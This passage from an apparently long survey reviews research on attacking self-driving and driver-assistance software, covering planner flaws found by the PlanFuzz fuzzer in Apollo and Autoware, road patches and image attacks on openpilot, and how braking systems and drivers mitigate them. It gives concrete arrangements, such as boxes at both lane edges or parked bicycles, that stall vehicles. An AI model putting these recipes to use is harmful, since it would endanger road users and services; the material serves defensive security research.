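A denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until it can no longer serve its users. Wan and colleagues call an attack on a planner semantic denial of service if it turns a normal driving decision into an overly cautious one, so that the vehicle arrives very late or never completes its trip. This includes making the vehicle stop suddenly in an emergency stop, stop permanently, or give up a manoeuvre that its route requires, such as a lane change. The word "semantic" distinguishes these failures from software crashes, because the program keeps running but makes the wrong driving decision.

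The attacker may only add common objects that follow traffic rules and driving norms. A box has to lie outside the lane, a pedestrian has to stay out of the vehicle's way, and a car has to keep to its lane. Putting a box in the middle of the lane doesn't count as an attack, because the vehicle should stop for it. The attacker needs to know which arrangement of objects triggers the flaw, but doesn't need a laser or access to the vehicle. PlanFuzz requires the planner's source code, which the planner's developers have and anyone can download if the stack is open source.

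Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might use such an attack to damage a robotaxi service, or that someone might use one to block the road outside a fire station.

### A clear lane that counts as blocked

One of the flaws is in the rule that Apollo 5.0 uses to decide whether its lane is wide enough to drive through. The rule starts with the full width of the lane. If a stationary object is near the lane, Apollo adds a safety margin around the object and subtracts any part of the lane that the margin covers. Let $w$ be the width of the lane, $m$ the margin, and $g_L$ and $g_R$ the gaps between the lane's edges and the nearest objects outside it on the left and right. The remaining width is

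$$f = w - \max(0,\,m-g_L) - \max(0,\,m-g_R),$$

and Apollo treats the lane as blocked if $f$ is smaller than the width of the vehicle. By default, the margin is 0.4 metres and the vehicle is 2.11 metres wide, including its mirrors.

Suppose two boxes stand just outside a lane 2.9 metres wide, one touching each edge. The rule leaves $2.9 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 2.1$ metres, one centimetre less than the vehicle needs, so the lane counts as blocked. Yet the vehicle would fit between the boxes with 39.5 centimetres to spare on each side. If the road has only one lane, the vehicle stops and stays there. Wan and colleagues use a lane of 2.7 metres, the minimum for urban roads, where the rule leaves 1.9 metres and the true clearance is 29.5 centimetres on each side.

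The formula also implies that a lane 2.91 metres wide or more (2.11 + 0.8) can't be blocked from outside. In a 2.7-metre lane, the attack needs two boxes, and their gaps from the lane edges must total less than 21 centimetres. In Apollo 6.0, the newest version at the time, the boxes can be up to 5 metres apart along the road.

Autoware has a similar rule with a margin of 1.2 metres, so two boxes can block any single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide. On a 2.7-metre lane, each box can be more than 80 centimetres from the edge. The Apollo flaw therefore affects only unusually narrow lanes, while the Autoware flaw affects nearly every ordinary lane, including typical 3.6-metre motorway lanes.

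### How PlanFuzz finds such arrangements

PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program many altered inputs until one causes a failure. Most fuzzers look for software crashes, which are easy to recognise. PlanFuzz has to recognise unjustified stops, and Wan and colleagues introduced planning invariants for this purpose.

A planning invariant consists of a driving scenario, a set of conditions on the objects nearby, and the behaviour that the planner should maintain as long as those conditions hold. For following a lane, it has the form

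$$\Big(\bigwedge_{x\in O} C(x)\Big)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\,\text{Stop},$$

where $O$ is the set of objects and $C(x)$ is the condition for object $x$. In words, if every object meets its condition, the vehicle must not stop. A stationary object meets it if every point of its outline is outside the lanes that the vehicle plans to use. A car has to follow the vehicle at a safe distance without going faster, or keep to another lane. A pedestrian has to stay off the road and not head towards it. The researchers based these conditions on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and wrote invariants for eight scenarios.

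Objects placed at random would often break the conditions, so PlanFuzz corrects an object's position after randomly placing or moving it. If a new box lands on the road, PlanFuzz shifts it to the nearest permitted spot. If a later change pushes a box from the roadside into the lane, PlanFuzz moves it across to the opposite side without changing its position along the road. The search can then continue in the same direction instead of getting stuck at the lane's edge.

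PlanFuzz guides its search by measuring how close the comparisons inside the planner's code came to a different result. The planner's decision gives little guidance because it stays the same until the flaw is triggered. Suppose the left box is already flush with the edge of the 2.9-metre lane. With the right box 30 centimetres from the lane, the remaining width exceeds the vehicle's width by 29 centimetres. At 10 centimetres the excess is 9 centimetres, and at the edge it falls below zero. The planner decides to drive on in the first two positions, but the search can use the shrinking excess to determine which way to move the box.

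To apply this to a whole planner, a developer marks the lines of code where the planner decides to stop. PlanFuzz then identifies all comparisons that can influence whether the program reaches those lines, and combines them into one distance:

$$D = \sum_{p\in P_{\text{crit}}} c_p\,d_p \;+\; \lambda\sum_{p\in P_{\text{other}}} c_p\,d_p .$$

Here $c_p$ measures how many branching steps separate comparison $p$ from a marked line, and $d_p$ measures how close the comparison came to a different result. The set $P_{\text{crit}}$ contains comparisons that directly determine which branch the program takes towards a marked line. Those in $P_{\text{other}}$ only affect values used later. They count for less, through the constant $\lambda$, because PlanFuzz can't tell which result would help. For a comparison in $P_{\text{crit}}$,

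$$d_p = \frac{n_{\text{away}}}{n_{\text{away}}+n_{\text{towards}}}\cdot\frac{\delta_p}{\delta_p^{\max}},$$

where $n_{\text{away}}$ and $n_{\text{towards}}$ count how often the program took the branch leading away from the marked line and the branch leading towards it. The smallest difference between the two compared values in the current run is $\delta_p$, and $\delta_p^{\max}$ is the largest difference so far in the search. If the program never reaches the comparison, $d_p$ is 1.

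PlanFuzz keeps the arrangements with the smallest distances, changes some of their objects, swaps objects between arrangements and tests the new arrangements. A run ends when it finds a flaw or when the best distance hasn't improved for 100 generations. One of the researchers, who knew the planners well, marked the code in less than an hour.

PlanFuzz tests the planner alone. It gives the planner the exact position and size of every object, so perception errors can't cause the stop. It also examines one decision at a time and restores the planner's internal state before each attempt, so the vehicle never moves in response. The search therefore doesn't show whether a flaw makes a moving vehicle stall, which the researchers tested separately for three of the flaws.

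### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They recorded normal drives on five routes per scenario in the LGSVL simulator and used each planning decision in the recordings as a starting point for the search. They report 11,912 starting points in their introduction but 28,789 in their evaluation. The decisions listed for the individual recordings add up to 28,880, so the larger figure is probably about right. Many of these starting points are fractions of a second apart in the same drive, so they represent far fewer distinct situations.

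| Stack and situation | Objects | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, following a lane | Objects just outside both lane edges | Fixed margin of 0.4 m | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, changing lanes | Car close behind in the same lane | Planner treats it as occupying the target lane | Lane change never happens |
| Apollo, passing a stopped vehicle | Object in front of the stopped vehicle | Planner mistakes the two for a traffic queue | Permanent stop |
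| Apollo, passing a stopped vehicle | Boxes off the road | Programming error exaggerates how much of the view they block | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, traffic lights | Pedestrian standing near the crossing | Distance threshold too large | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, traffic lights | Pedestrian walking away from the junction | Planner treats anyone getting closer to the vehicle as about to cross | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
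| Apollo, stop sign | Two parked bicycles off the road | Planner treats them as waiting traffic | Permanent stop |
| Autoware, following a lane | Objects outside both lane edges | Fixed margin of 1.2 m | Permanent stop |
| Autoware, following a lane | Cars in both neighbouring lanes | Same margin, applied to the cars' predicted paths | Emergency stop |

All seven Apollo flaws were confirmed in both tested versions, 5.0 and 6.0. The table lists only two flaws for Autoware, but the researchers ran it only in the two lane-following scenarios and ran Apollo in all eight, so the counts don't show that Autoware's planner is better. They report no flaws for parking or for junctions without signs or signals.

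Wan and colleagues count seven flaws that can cause a permanent stop. Six are clear cases, but the seventh involves the pedestrian walking away from the junction, who would soon be gone. An attacker would need a succession of moving objects to keep the vehicle stopped. The researchers suggest several small robots, because Apollo treats unknown moving objects as pedestrians.

The researchers also report no false positives, based on a manual check of every flaw. That result depends on the invariants, which are their judgement of when a driver should keep going. Few people would think a car should wait indefinitely for two parked bicycles. But a careful driver might well slow down for a pedestrian who has just left the crossing and could turn back, and some might hesitate at a gap with 30 centimetres on each side.

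### How much the search design helped

The researchers tested PlanFuzz's design by removing parts of it and measuring how long each version took to find the same flaws. They ran each version ten times for up to 24 hours. The complete tool took 46 seconds on average, compared with 208 seconds when random sampling replaced the distance measure and 165 seconds without the step that corrects object positions. A general-purpose fuzzer with neither feature found none of the nine flaws within 24 hours.

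The comparison favours PlanFuzz because it uses only starting points from which the complete tool had already succeeded. Much of the benefit of the distance measure comes from one flaw, in Apollo's lane-blocking rule, for which the average time rose from 165 seconds to 1,278 without the measure. For the other eight flaws, the average rose from about 32 seconds to 74.

The flaws are easy to find once the invariants define an unjustified stop and the objects are kept off the road. Even random sampling then finds every flaw in about 21 minutes or less on average, at least from a favourable starting point. The invariants are probably the most useful part of the method for developers, because they can use them to check for needless stops in ordinary simulation tests.

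### Three flaws in a moving vehicle

The researchers then built three of the attacks in LGSVL and ran them with the complete Apollo or Autoware stack, including perception, localization and control. They ran these simulations more than ten times but don't report how often the attacks succeeded.

In the Autoware test, two cardboard boxes stood well outside the lane. The vehicle began to slow as soon as it detected them and stopped about 10 metres away. It was still there after about 30 minutes, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never start moving again.

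The vehicle can stop without braking abruptly. Autoware accounts for stationary objects up to 35 metres ahead, so a vehicle that stops 10 metres before the boxes has about 25 metres to brake. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 1.4 m/s² from 30 km/h and 3.9 m/s² from 50 km/h. Wan and colleagues warn of rear-end collisions, but a driver behind would have more time to react than in the mirror experiments, where the vehicle stopped abruptly.

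They also checked whether real sensor data would trigger this flaw. They marked a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and manually drove a LiDAR-equipped Lincoln through. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The car would have had about 70 centimetres of clearance on each side even if the objects had touched the lane's edges. Although the test was open-loop, it shows that the flaw is not limited to the simulator's sensor data.

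The stop-sign attack on Apollo uses two parked bicycles. At a four-way stop, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier and waits until they have left. The list includes any bicycle near a stop line and within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, even if the bicycle is off the road and has no rider. Apollo has a timeout for this wait, but it works only when a single vehicle or bicycle remains on the list. In simulation, the vehicle waited at a junction with no other traffic when the two bicycles were present, and drove through normally without them.

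In the lane-change attack, the attacker simply drives behind the vehicle. Apollo treats any car as occupying the target lane if part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. Suppose both lanes have width $w$ and the attacker's car is 2.11 metres wide. If the car drives in the middle of its own lane, its nearer side is

$$w - \frac{2.11}{2}$$

from the centre of the target lane. This is less than 2.5 metres for lanes up to about 3.55 metres wide. In a 3.6-metre lane, the attacker has to drive only 5 centimetres off-centre. The vehicle in the simulation stayed in its lane and missed its turn, although the target lane was empty.

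This test has an unusually good baseline because the benign run also included a car following behind, slightly farther to the other side, and Apollo changed lanes without difficulty. The difference therefore comes from the car's sideways position, not its presence. The attacker must follow within about 8 metres, a gap of one second at 30 km/h but only 0.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so the attack would look like tailgating at higher speeds. Wan and colleagues argue that an attacker who keeps this up could prevent the vehicle from ever reaching its destination, but they simulated only one missed turn.

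### Smaller margins and the risk of contact

Only one of the nine flaws is likely a programming error, which a patch could fix. Before the vehicle moves into the oncoming lane, Apollo checks whether an object blocks too much of the vehicle's view. It doesn't reset its measurements between objects, so it can treat two small boxes on opposite sides of the road as one wide obstacle.

The other eight come from thresholds or rules that are too cautious, and correcting these is harder because the caution also prevents collisions. The margin beside an object has to cover errors in the object's detected position, in the vehicle's estimate of its own position and in its steering. A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Its assumptions, which are not results from the study, are that these errors together shift the vehicle sideways by a normally distributed amount and that the vehicle passes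 between two objects in the narrowest gap the rule allows.

| Margin on each side (m) | Narrowest gap allowed (m) | Chance of contact, standard deviation 10 cm (%) | Chance of contact, standard deviation 15 cm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.91 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.71 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.51 | 4.6 | 18 |

Reducing Apollo's margin from 0.4 to 0.2 metres would let the vehicle through every lane that meets the urban minimum, but it would also make contact hundreds of times more likely in the tightest gaps if the standard deviation is 10 centimetres. By this measure, 0.4 metres is defensible for a vehicle travelling at normal speed, while Autoware's 1.2 metres is much harder to justify.

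Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the vehicle slows, since a slower vehicle needs less distance from objects. A planner with such a margin could slow to walking pace and creep between the boxes, so the attack would delay the vehicle by a few seconds instead of ending its trip. They did not build or test this, and they point out that the right margin would also depend on the vehicle's size and the road conditions. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements, such as objects placed close to both edges of a lane. But bins on collection day may look similar, and the planner would still have to decide whether to drive on.

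The other rules involve similar trade-offs. If Apollo's timeout at stop signs applied to any number of waiting vehicles, parked bicycles could no longer hold Apollo up forever, but it might pull out in front of two drivers who were slow to start. With a narrower threshold for lane changes, the planner would ignore the car behind, but it might also miss a car that had begun to drift into the target lane.

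A single fatal crash can lead to lawsuits and end a business, so companies have a reason to accept stalls in return for fewer collisions. Wan and colleagues therefore expect commercial planners to have similar flaws. This is plausible, but they tested only open-source planners, and the thresholds apply only to those releases.

### Whether a remote operator solves the problem

Remote operators could help end a permanent stop, because a person looking at the camera images could see at once that two boxes beside the road aren't in the way. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this can work, but they cite a filmed ride in which a Waymo robotaxi got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car called remote operators twice, which made the situation worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come. The total delay was more than ten minutes. The car's display showed the surroundings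 correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner, but Waymo published no official explanation.

Whether an operator can free the vehicle depends on what the operator is allowed to override. If the operator can only suggest a path and the planner checks it against the same margin, the vehicle will stay stopped. An operator who can suspend the margin becomes responsible for judging from camera images whether the vehicle fits through a narrow gap.

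Remote help also does little against the other outcomes. An emergency stop is over before an operator can respond. A vehicle that gives up a lane change keeps driving and plans a new route, so it may never call for help.

An attacker can also create more work than the operators can handle. If each stall takes two minutes to resolve, an operator can clear 30 an hour. The boxes stay in place, so every vehicle with the same planner stops there until someone removes them or the company reroutes its fleet. Rerouting keeps the vehicles moving, but passengers on that road lose the service.

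### Triggering the flaws with phantoms

An attacker might also use phantom objects instead of real boxes. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues list this among the threats that researchers have barely explored. They propose placing phantoms beside the road to exploit a flaw in the planner, and combining several attacks in sequence to hold a vehicle at a junction permanently, but they don't test either idea in their experiments. They list only the study by Wan and colleagues under attacks on planning.

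An attacker exploiting such a flaw wouldn't have to create a phantom close in front of the vehicle, which is difficult. In simulation, Autoware stopped 10 metres before the boxes, so roadside phantoms could stay at a distance where they are easier to create. They also wouldn't need to move, since the planner reacts to stationary objects.

An attack using phantom objects would still need them on both sides of the lane. Two objects 4.4 metres apart are separated by about 25 degrees when seen from 10 metres away, but the equipment in the 2019 spoofing study covered only about eight degrees. An attacker would need wider coverage, a second laser, or a real box in place of one phantom. The phantom would also have to last as long as the stop, as one did in that study when it held Apollo at a green light. For a permanent stop, a cardboard box is cheaper and more reliable. A phantom would be more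 useful for a sudden stop at a chosen moment, since it leaves nothing for investigators to find.

Zhang and colleagues caution that attacks on planning depend heavily on the scenario, because they exploit particular maps, traffic rules and planner settings. Each of the Apollo flaws requires a specific situation, such as a narrow lane or a four-way stop. Autoware's wide margin is an exception, because an attacker can exploit it on a single-lane road of ordinary width.

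### Stalls in learned planners

Apollo and Autoware made their decisions with hand-written rules, in which a developer can find the number 0.4 and change it. A driving network has no such number, but it can still stall. In closed-loop tests by Zeng and colleagues, SimLingo finished all ten routes without an attack. Altering one camera frame in ten made it get stuck on five to ten of them, depending on the attack.

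Not all of these stalls were needless stops, because a vehicle can also get stuck after crashing or leaving the road. The clearest needless stops came from the colour-shifting attack NCF, which stalled the vehicle at the start of every route.

Zeng and colleagues call this "static freezing" and consider it a minor threat compared with attacks that steer the vehicle off the road. That is reasonable if threats are judged by injury to passengers, especially when the vehicle never sets off. But a robotaxi service fails completely if its fleet doesn't move, and a vehicle that freezes in traffic also blocks other road users.

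The attack in the SimLingo tests changes the camera image digitally, so perception is no longer correct and the attacker needs access to the image data. The tests therefore don't show that harmless objects can make a learned planner stop the vehicle.

Planning invariants could help test neural network planners for such flaws, because they describe how the vehicle should behave, whatever software it runs. A tester could place boxes beside a simulated road and check whether the vehicle keeps driving. PlanFuzz's distance measure relies on comparisons in the planner's code, so it would have to be replaced. Wan and colleagues suggest using the network's gradients. Repairing a flaw would probably be harder than finding it, because the developer would have to retrain the network and then check that the vehicle still stops for objects in its way.

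## Driver-assistance simulations with emergency braking and a human driver

Most of the simulated vehicles described so far had nobody on board to correct mistakes. With driver assistance, a supervising driver can step in at any time, and the car often has a separate emergency braking system. An attack has to cause a crash before either can prevent it. Three studies simulated such attacks on openpilot, the driver-assistance system introduced in the first section.

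openpilot steers the car along the middle of the detected lane, which is called lane centring. It also has adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for a car ahead. Many cars add forward-collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver if a collision seems imminent.

### A dirty patch that bends the lane

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a road patch with printed grey stains that look like dirt. The real lane lines stay visible, but openpilot detects a lane that bends to one side and steers the car along it.

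Fooling openpilot in a single frame has almost no effect. The steering angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees per camera frame, which at 45 mph moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to work in many frames in a row, even as the swerve changes the camera's view. The researchers predicted the car's path, calculated what the camera would record from each new position, and optimised the patch for the whole sequence. A 36-metre patch succeeded in every scenario when optimised this way, and in half of them when optimised for a single frame.

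They counted an attack as successful if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. A car of width $C$ in the centre of a lane of width $L$ has a margin of

$$m = \frac{L-C}{2}$$

on each side. This is 0.735 metres on their highway and 0.285 metres on their local road. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5 percent of cases and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

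The researchers then ran openpilot in the LGSVL simulator with the patch on the virtual road. Every attacked run ended in a collision. On a highway at 65 mph, the car hit a concrete barrier after an average of 0.97 seconds. On a local road at 45 mph, it hit an oncoming truck after an average of 1.36 seconds. Without the patch, the car strayed less than 2 centimetres on average. The study lists 100 attacked runs per scenario, but it also describes ten runs from each of 18 starting positions, which would make 180.

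The simulation had no driver and no emergency brake, so it shows what happens if nobody intervenes. The claim that a driver would react too late is based on comparing the attack's time of about one second with a driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds. But a driver who distrusted the patch could take over before the car swerved. To test this, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people images of the approach. Fewer than 25 percent would have taken over before the patch took effect, even with the most visible version.

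### The check on a real Toyota

To include the usual safety features, Sato and colleagues installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry, which has its own collision warning and emergency braking. They drove it at 28 mph on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They replaced the output of openpilot's lane detector with a sequence recorded in the simulated attack, rather than laying a patch.

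The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten without an attack. The collision warning sounded in five of the attacked runs, on average only 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never observed emergency braking. The lane-departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering.

This is good evidence that a false lane can make a real car steer out of its lane before the standard safety features help. It doesn't show that a patch on a real road would produce the false lane, because the researchers tested that step only with a printed road at 1:12 scale. Emergency braking may also respond differently to a barrier or a truck than to cardboard boxes.

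### Why a steering error leaves less time

An error in steering curves the car's path. If the curvature changes by $\Delta\kappa$ at speed $v$, the car drifts sideways by about

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^2\,\Delta\kappa\,t^2 \quad\text{and reaches the lane line after}\quad t = \frac{1}{v}\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\Delta\kappa}} .$$

Suppose an attack turns the steering wheel by 10 degrees in a car with a 15:1 steering ratio and a 2.7-metre wheelbase. Ignoring tyre slip, the curvature of the car's path changes by 0.0043 per metre. At 50 mph, the car crosses the 0.735-metre highway margin in about 0.8 seconds, plus part of the time the steering takes to turn. After 2.5 seconds it would be 6.7 metres off course, almost two lane widths.

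An error in the estimated distance to the car ahead takes longer to cause a crash. A car at 50 mph that is 80 metres behind one at 30 mph takes nine seconds to reach it. If the driver notices the danger only at 40 metres and takes 2.5 seconds to react, 17.6 metres remain, and braking at 2.3 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. Emergency braking is also more useful against this kind of error than against lane errors, because it monitors the road ahead and not the car's position in its lane.

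### Emergency braking, safety checks and a driver together

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added emergency braking and a human driver to the simulation. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, its official simulator. The car travelled at 50 mph on a dry highway and approached a slower car from 60 or 230 metres away. There were six scenarios. In four of them, the car ahead kept its speed, accelerated, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the other two, another car cut in or one of two cars ahead changed lanes.

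The researchers injected errors instead of rendering a patch. The distance attack made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away, starting at 80 metres. The steering attack altered the curvature of the planned path. The researchers describe this as a 3 percent deviation, corresponding to a steering change of up to 10 degrees. A mixed attack combined both. They ran each type of attack 120 times per setting, with ten runs for each combination of scenario and starting distance.

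Without any protection, every attacked run ended in an accident, which was a collision with the car ahead or a departure from the lane. One reason was that openpilot stopped detecting the car ahead once it was about two metres away, and so accelerated into it. Distance errors also caused lane departures in 17.5 percent of runs, for example when the car took a curve too fast.

openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack. Ten of these were in the 20 runs in which the car ahead braked to a stop. The interventions may therefore have prevented some accidents that the attack didn't cause.

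The researchers tested three kinds of intervention. Emergency braking used either the same falsified data as openpilot or data from an independent source. Safety checks, copied from openpilot's hardware, limited acceleration to 2 m/s² and deceleration to 3.5 m/s². A simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or another sign of danger, such as a gap of less than one car length. The table gives the percentage of accidents prevented.

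| Active interventions | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and safety checks | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Emergency braking, falsified data | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Emergency braking, independent data | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| All three, falsified data | 50.8 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| All three, independent data | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |

The researchers did not test the safety checks alone. The 40 percent figure for the driver under the distance attack is also uncertain, because the accident rates listed beside it work out to 48 percent.

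Independent emergency braking prevented every accident from the distance attack, but the simulated system brakes unusually early. It applies 90 percent of full braking once the time-to-collision falls below $v/3.8$, with $v$ in metres per second. At 50 mph the threshold is 5.9 seconds, which is a gap of 53 metres behind a car travelling at 30 mph. Slowing at less than 1 m/s² from there would be enough to avoid a collision. A production system that brakes later, as the Camry's seems to, would probably prevent fewer accidents.

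Against the steering attack, the best combination prevented 53.3 percent of accidents. It prevented accidents in only six more runs than the driver did alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Emergency braking alone prevented about 40 percent of these accidents, although it isn't designed to keep a car in its lane. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was also accelerating towards the one ahead, so the brake stopped it before it left the lane. This works only when there is a car ahead, as there was in all six scenarios. The road-patch attack was designed for open roads, where emergency braking would have nothing to respond to until the car was heading for a barrier or oncoming traffic.

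### How interventions can conflict

Under the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2 percent of accidents, but all three interventions together prevented only 50 to 52 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which overrode the driver in their simulation even when the car needed steering more than braking.

Their results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. The driver with safety checks and no emergency braking prevented only 38.3 percent, and adding emergency braking raised the rate, so the drop appeared when the researchers added the safety checks. The checks would have made the driver's braking less effective if they also limited it to 3.5 m/s², but the researchers don't state whether the limit applied to the driver. In a real car, the checks apply to openpilot's commands, and the driver's foot acts directly on the brake.

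The simulated driver also leaves the steering angle unchanged when braking in an emergency, so under a mixed attack the car may keep turning the wrong way. Real drivers can brake and steer at once, and an emergency braking system normally leaves the steering to them. Some of the conflict therefore probably comes from how the simulation combines commands.

A neural network trained to take over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's is a clearer example of a protection creating a new danger. Under the distance attack, it reduced collisions with the car ahead from 82.5 to 1.7 percent of runs. But lane departures rose from 17.5 to 65.8 percent, because the network was poor at keeping the car centred.

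### What a faster driver changes

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with only the driver active and varied the driver's reaction time. The table again gives the percentage of accidents prevented.

| Reaction time (s) | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| 2.0 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 2.5 | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
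| 3.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| 3.5 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |

The share of steering accidents prevented fell from 77.5 to 40 percent as the driver's reaction time rose from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds. More than half of that drop came between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, as one would expect if a steering error leaves little time to react. The smaller fluctuations may be due to chance, since a rate based on 120 runs can easily be off by nine percentage points.

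Under the distance attack, even a driver who reacted in one second prevented only about half of the accidents, probably because the driver often noticed the danger too late or not at all. At the standard reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver braked in only 66 percent of runs. The rule about following distance also helps little, because a car closing at 20 mph covers a five-metre gap in less than 0.6 seconds.

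In the steering simulations, the driver prevented 48 percent of accidents, although a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond should prevent almost none if a patch can push a car out of its lane in about a second. The injected error may have developed more slowly than the one in the road-patch study.

The driver may also have begun to intervene before the attack. One rule makes the driver steer back when the car is within 0.5 metres of a lane line, and openpilot came closer than that without an attack in four of the six scenarios. In three scenarios, the time-to-collision fell low enough to trigger a collision warning without an attack. By these figures, at least one rule would have applied in five of the six scenarios. The study reports no attack-free runs with the driver active, so it is uncertain how much of the prevention was a response to the attack.

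### Attacks timed against cruise control

An attacker who can alter the camera images inside the car can choose when to attack. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a malicious software update to add small changes to the part of the image showing the car ahead, which made openpilot overestimate the distance and accelerate. The attack started when accelerating would be dangerous and recalculated the changes as the car moved.

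In CARLA, a car running openpilot 0.8.9 at 60 mph approached a slower car from 75 metres away. Without protection, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Making the same kind of image changes at random times caused a collision in only 3.5 percent of runs.

With safety checks and a simulated driver, the attack still succeeded in 82.6 percent of runs when emergency braking was off or used the attacked camera. It succeeded in 48.7 percent when emergency braking used an independent camera. A more conventional method of altering the image caused collisions in 53.4 percent of runs without protection but in none with it, because the simulated driver noticed the changes every time.

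Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of the shared camera by recording the control commands that the attack had caused openpilot to issue, then replaying them with unaltered camera images. Emergency braking could then detect the car ahead correctly, and the attack's success rate fell from 82.6 to 34.5 percent.

Independent emergency braking prevented only about half of the collisions in the study by Zhou and colleagues, compared with all of them in the study by Chen and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues explain that their attack changes the car's motion gradually, which delays emergency braking until too little distance is left. The studies also used different speeds, simulators and openpilot versions, so comparing them doesn't show which factor matters most.

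The researchers also tested the attack on a Lexus with openpilot, using a mock-up car made of plastic pipe and pulled by two small robots. Without the attack, the Lexus followed the mock-up at about 5 mph. With the attack and a set speed of 28 mph, it hit the mock-up 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after a collision warning. Even if the Lexus was at its full set speed, a driver who braked at 7.5 m/s² within 0.8 to 1.5 seconds of the warning would have avoided the collision, although the researchers conclude that the warning leaves a driver too little time.

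### How realistic the simulated driver is

All three studies use 2.5 seconds as the driver's average reaction time. Sato and colleagues took this figure from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. In the handbook, this is the time that a driver who is already controlling the car needs to start braking.

Sato and colleagues argue that people supervising an automated system probably react more slowly. They cite a simulator study in which 40 percent of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. But a driver with their hands on the wheel may feel it turn and correct it sooner.

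The rules for what the simulated driver notices matter as much as the reaction delay. The driver in the cruise-control study detects any listed anomaly within 10 milliseconds, far faster than a person could. One of these anomalies is a visible change in the camera image on the car's display. When the researchers lowered the threshold for noticing this change from 15 percent to 1 percent, the attack's success rate fell from 82.6 to 20.4 percent. But a real driver mostly looks through the windscreen. The attack doesn't alter that view, and the driver can see the car ahead getting closer.

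Records of real driving suggest that this visual cue is a better basis for a simulated driver. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 cases in which drivers took over from an assistance system, from 364 drivers. When the car was closing on another, drivers braked according to looming, which is the closing speed $c$ divided by the gap $s$. The model they fitted to 822 cases gives the braking command, in m/s², as

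$$a = 3.21\; v^{0.74}\, s^{-0.22}\, \frac{c}{s},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, and the gap and looming are those of 0.34 seconds earlier. For a car at 50 mph that is 40 metres behind one at 30 mph, the formula gives about 3.2 m/s², more than three times what it needs to avoid a collision. A driver who waited for the gap to shrink to one car length would already be too late.

Real takeovers also take time to have an effect. In cases with braking, the average time-to-collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Of 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead at that moment, 78.5 percent became more critical in the next five seconds than in the previous five.

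These records cannot simply replace the fixed delay. They include only drivers who took over and omit those who failed to notice the danger. Wang and Zhou also caution that the 0.34 seconds is not a measured human reaction time, and they cite an earlier study in which takeovers in non-critical situations took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A simulation that gives every driver the same delay leaves out this variation, even though a few slow drivers could account for many of the crashes.

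Evidence on sudden steering errors is scarcer. The model by Wang and Zhou covers only braking behind another car. Laboratory studies of takeovers often give drivers much more time to react than a road patch would. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, drivers in a simulator were asked to take over when they were seven seconds from a collision. To test whether a person can correct a swerve that crosses the lane line in about one second, researchers would have to put people in a driving simulator and apply the steering error without warning.

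## Tests on real vehicles and real sensors

Simulations of perception attacks rely on assumptions that can only be checked on real hardware. In simulation, researchers assumed that stop-sign attackers knew the car's detector and that LiDAR removal attackers could keep a laser aimed at a moving sensor. Researchers have since tested traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars, spoofing lasers on newer LiDARs, and mirrors on a real vehicle.

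Some of these tests measured whether an attack gave the sensor false data, and others measured whether it made the detector report the wrong objects or changed what the vehicle did. Most of the physical evidence concerns sensors and detectors.

### Attacked signs and four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed-limit signs. Two later studies of sign attacks each tested one car model and tried each attack only once.

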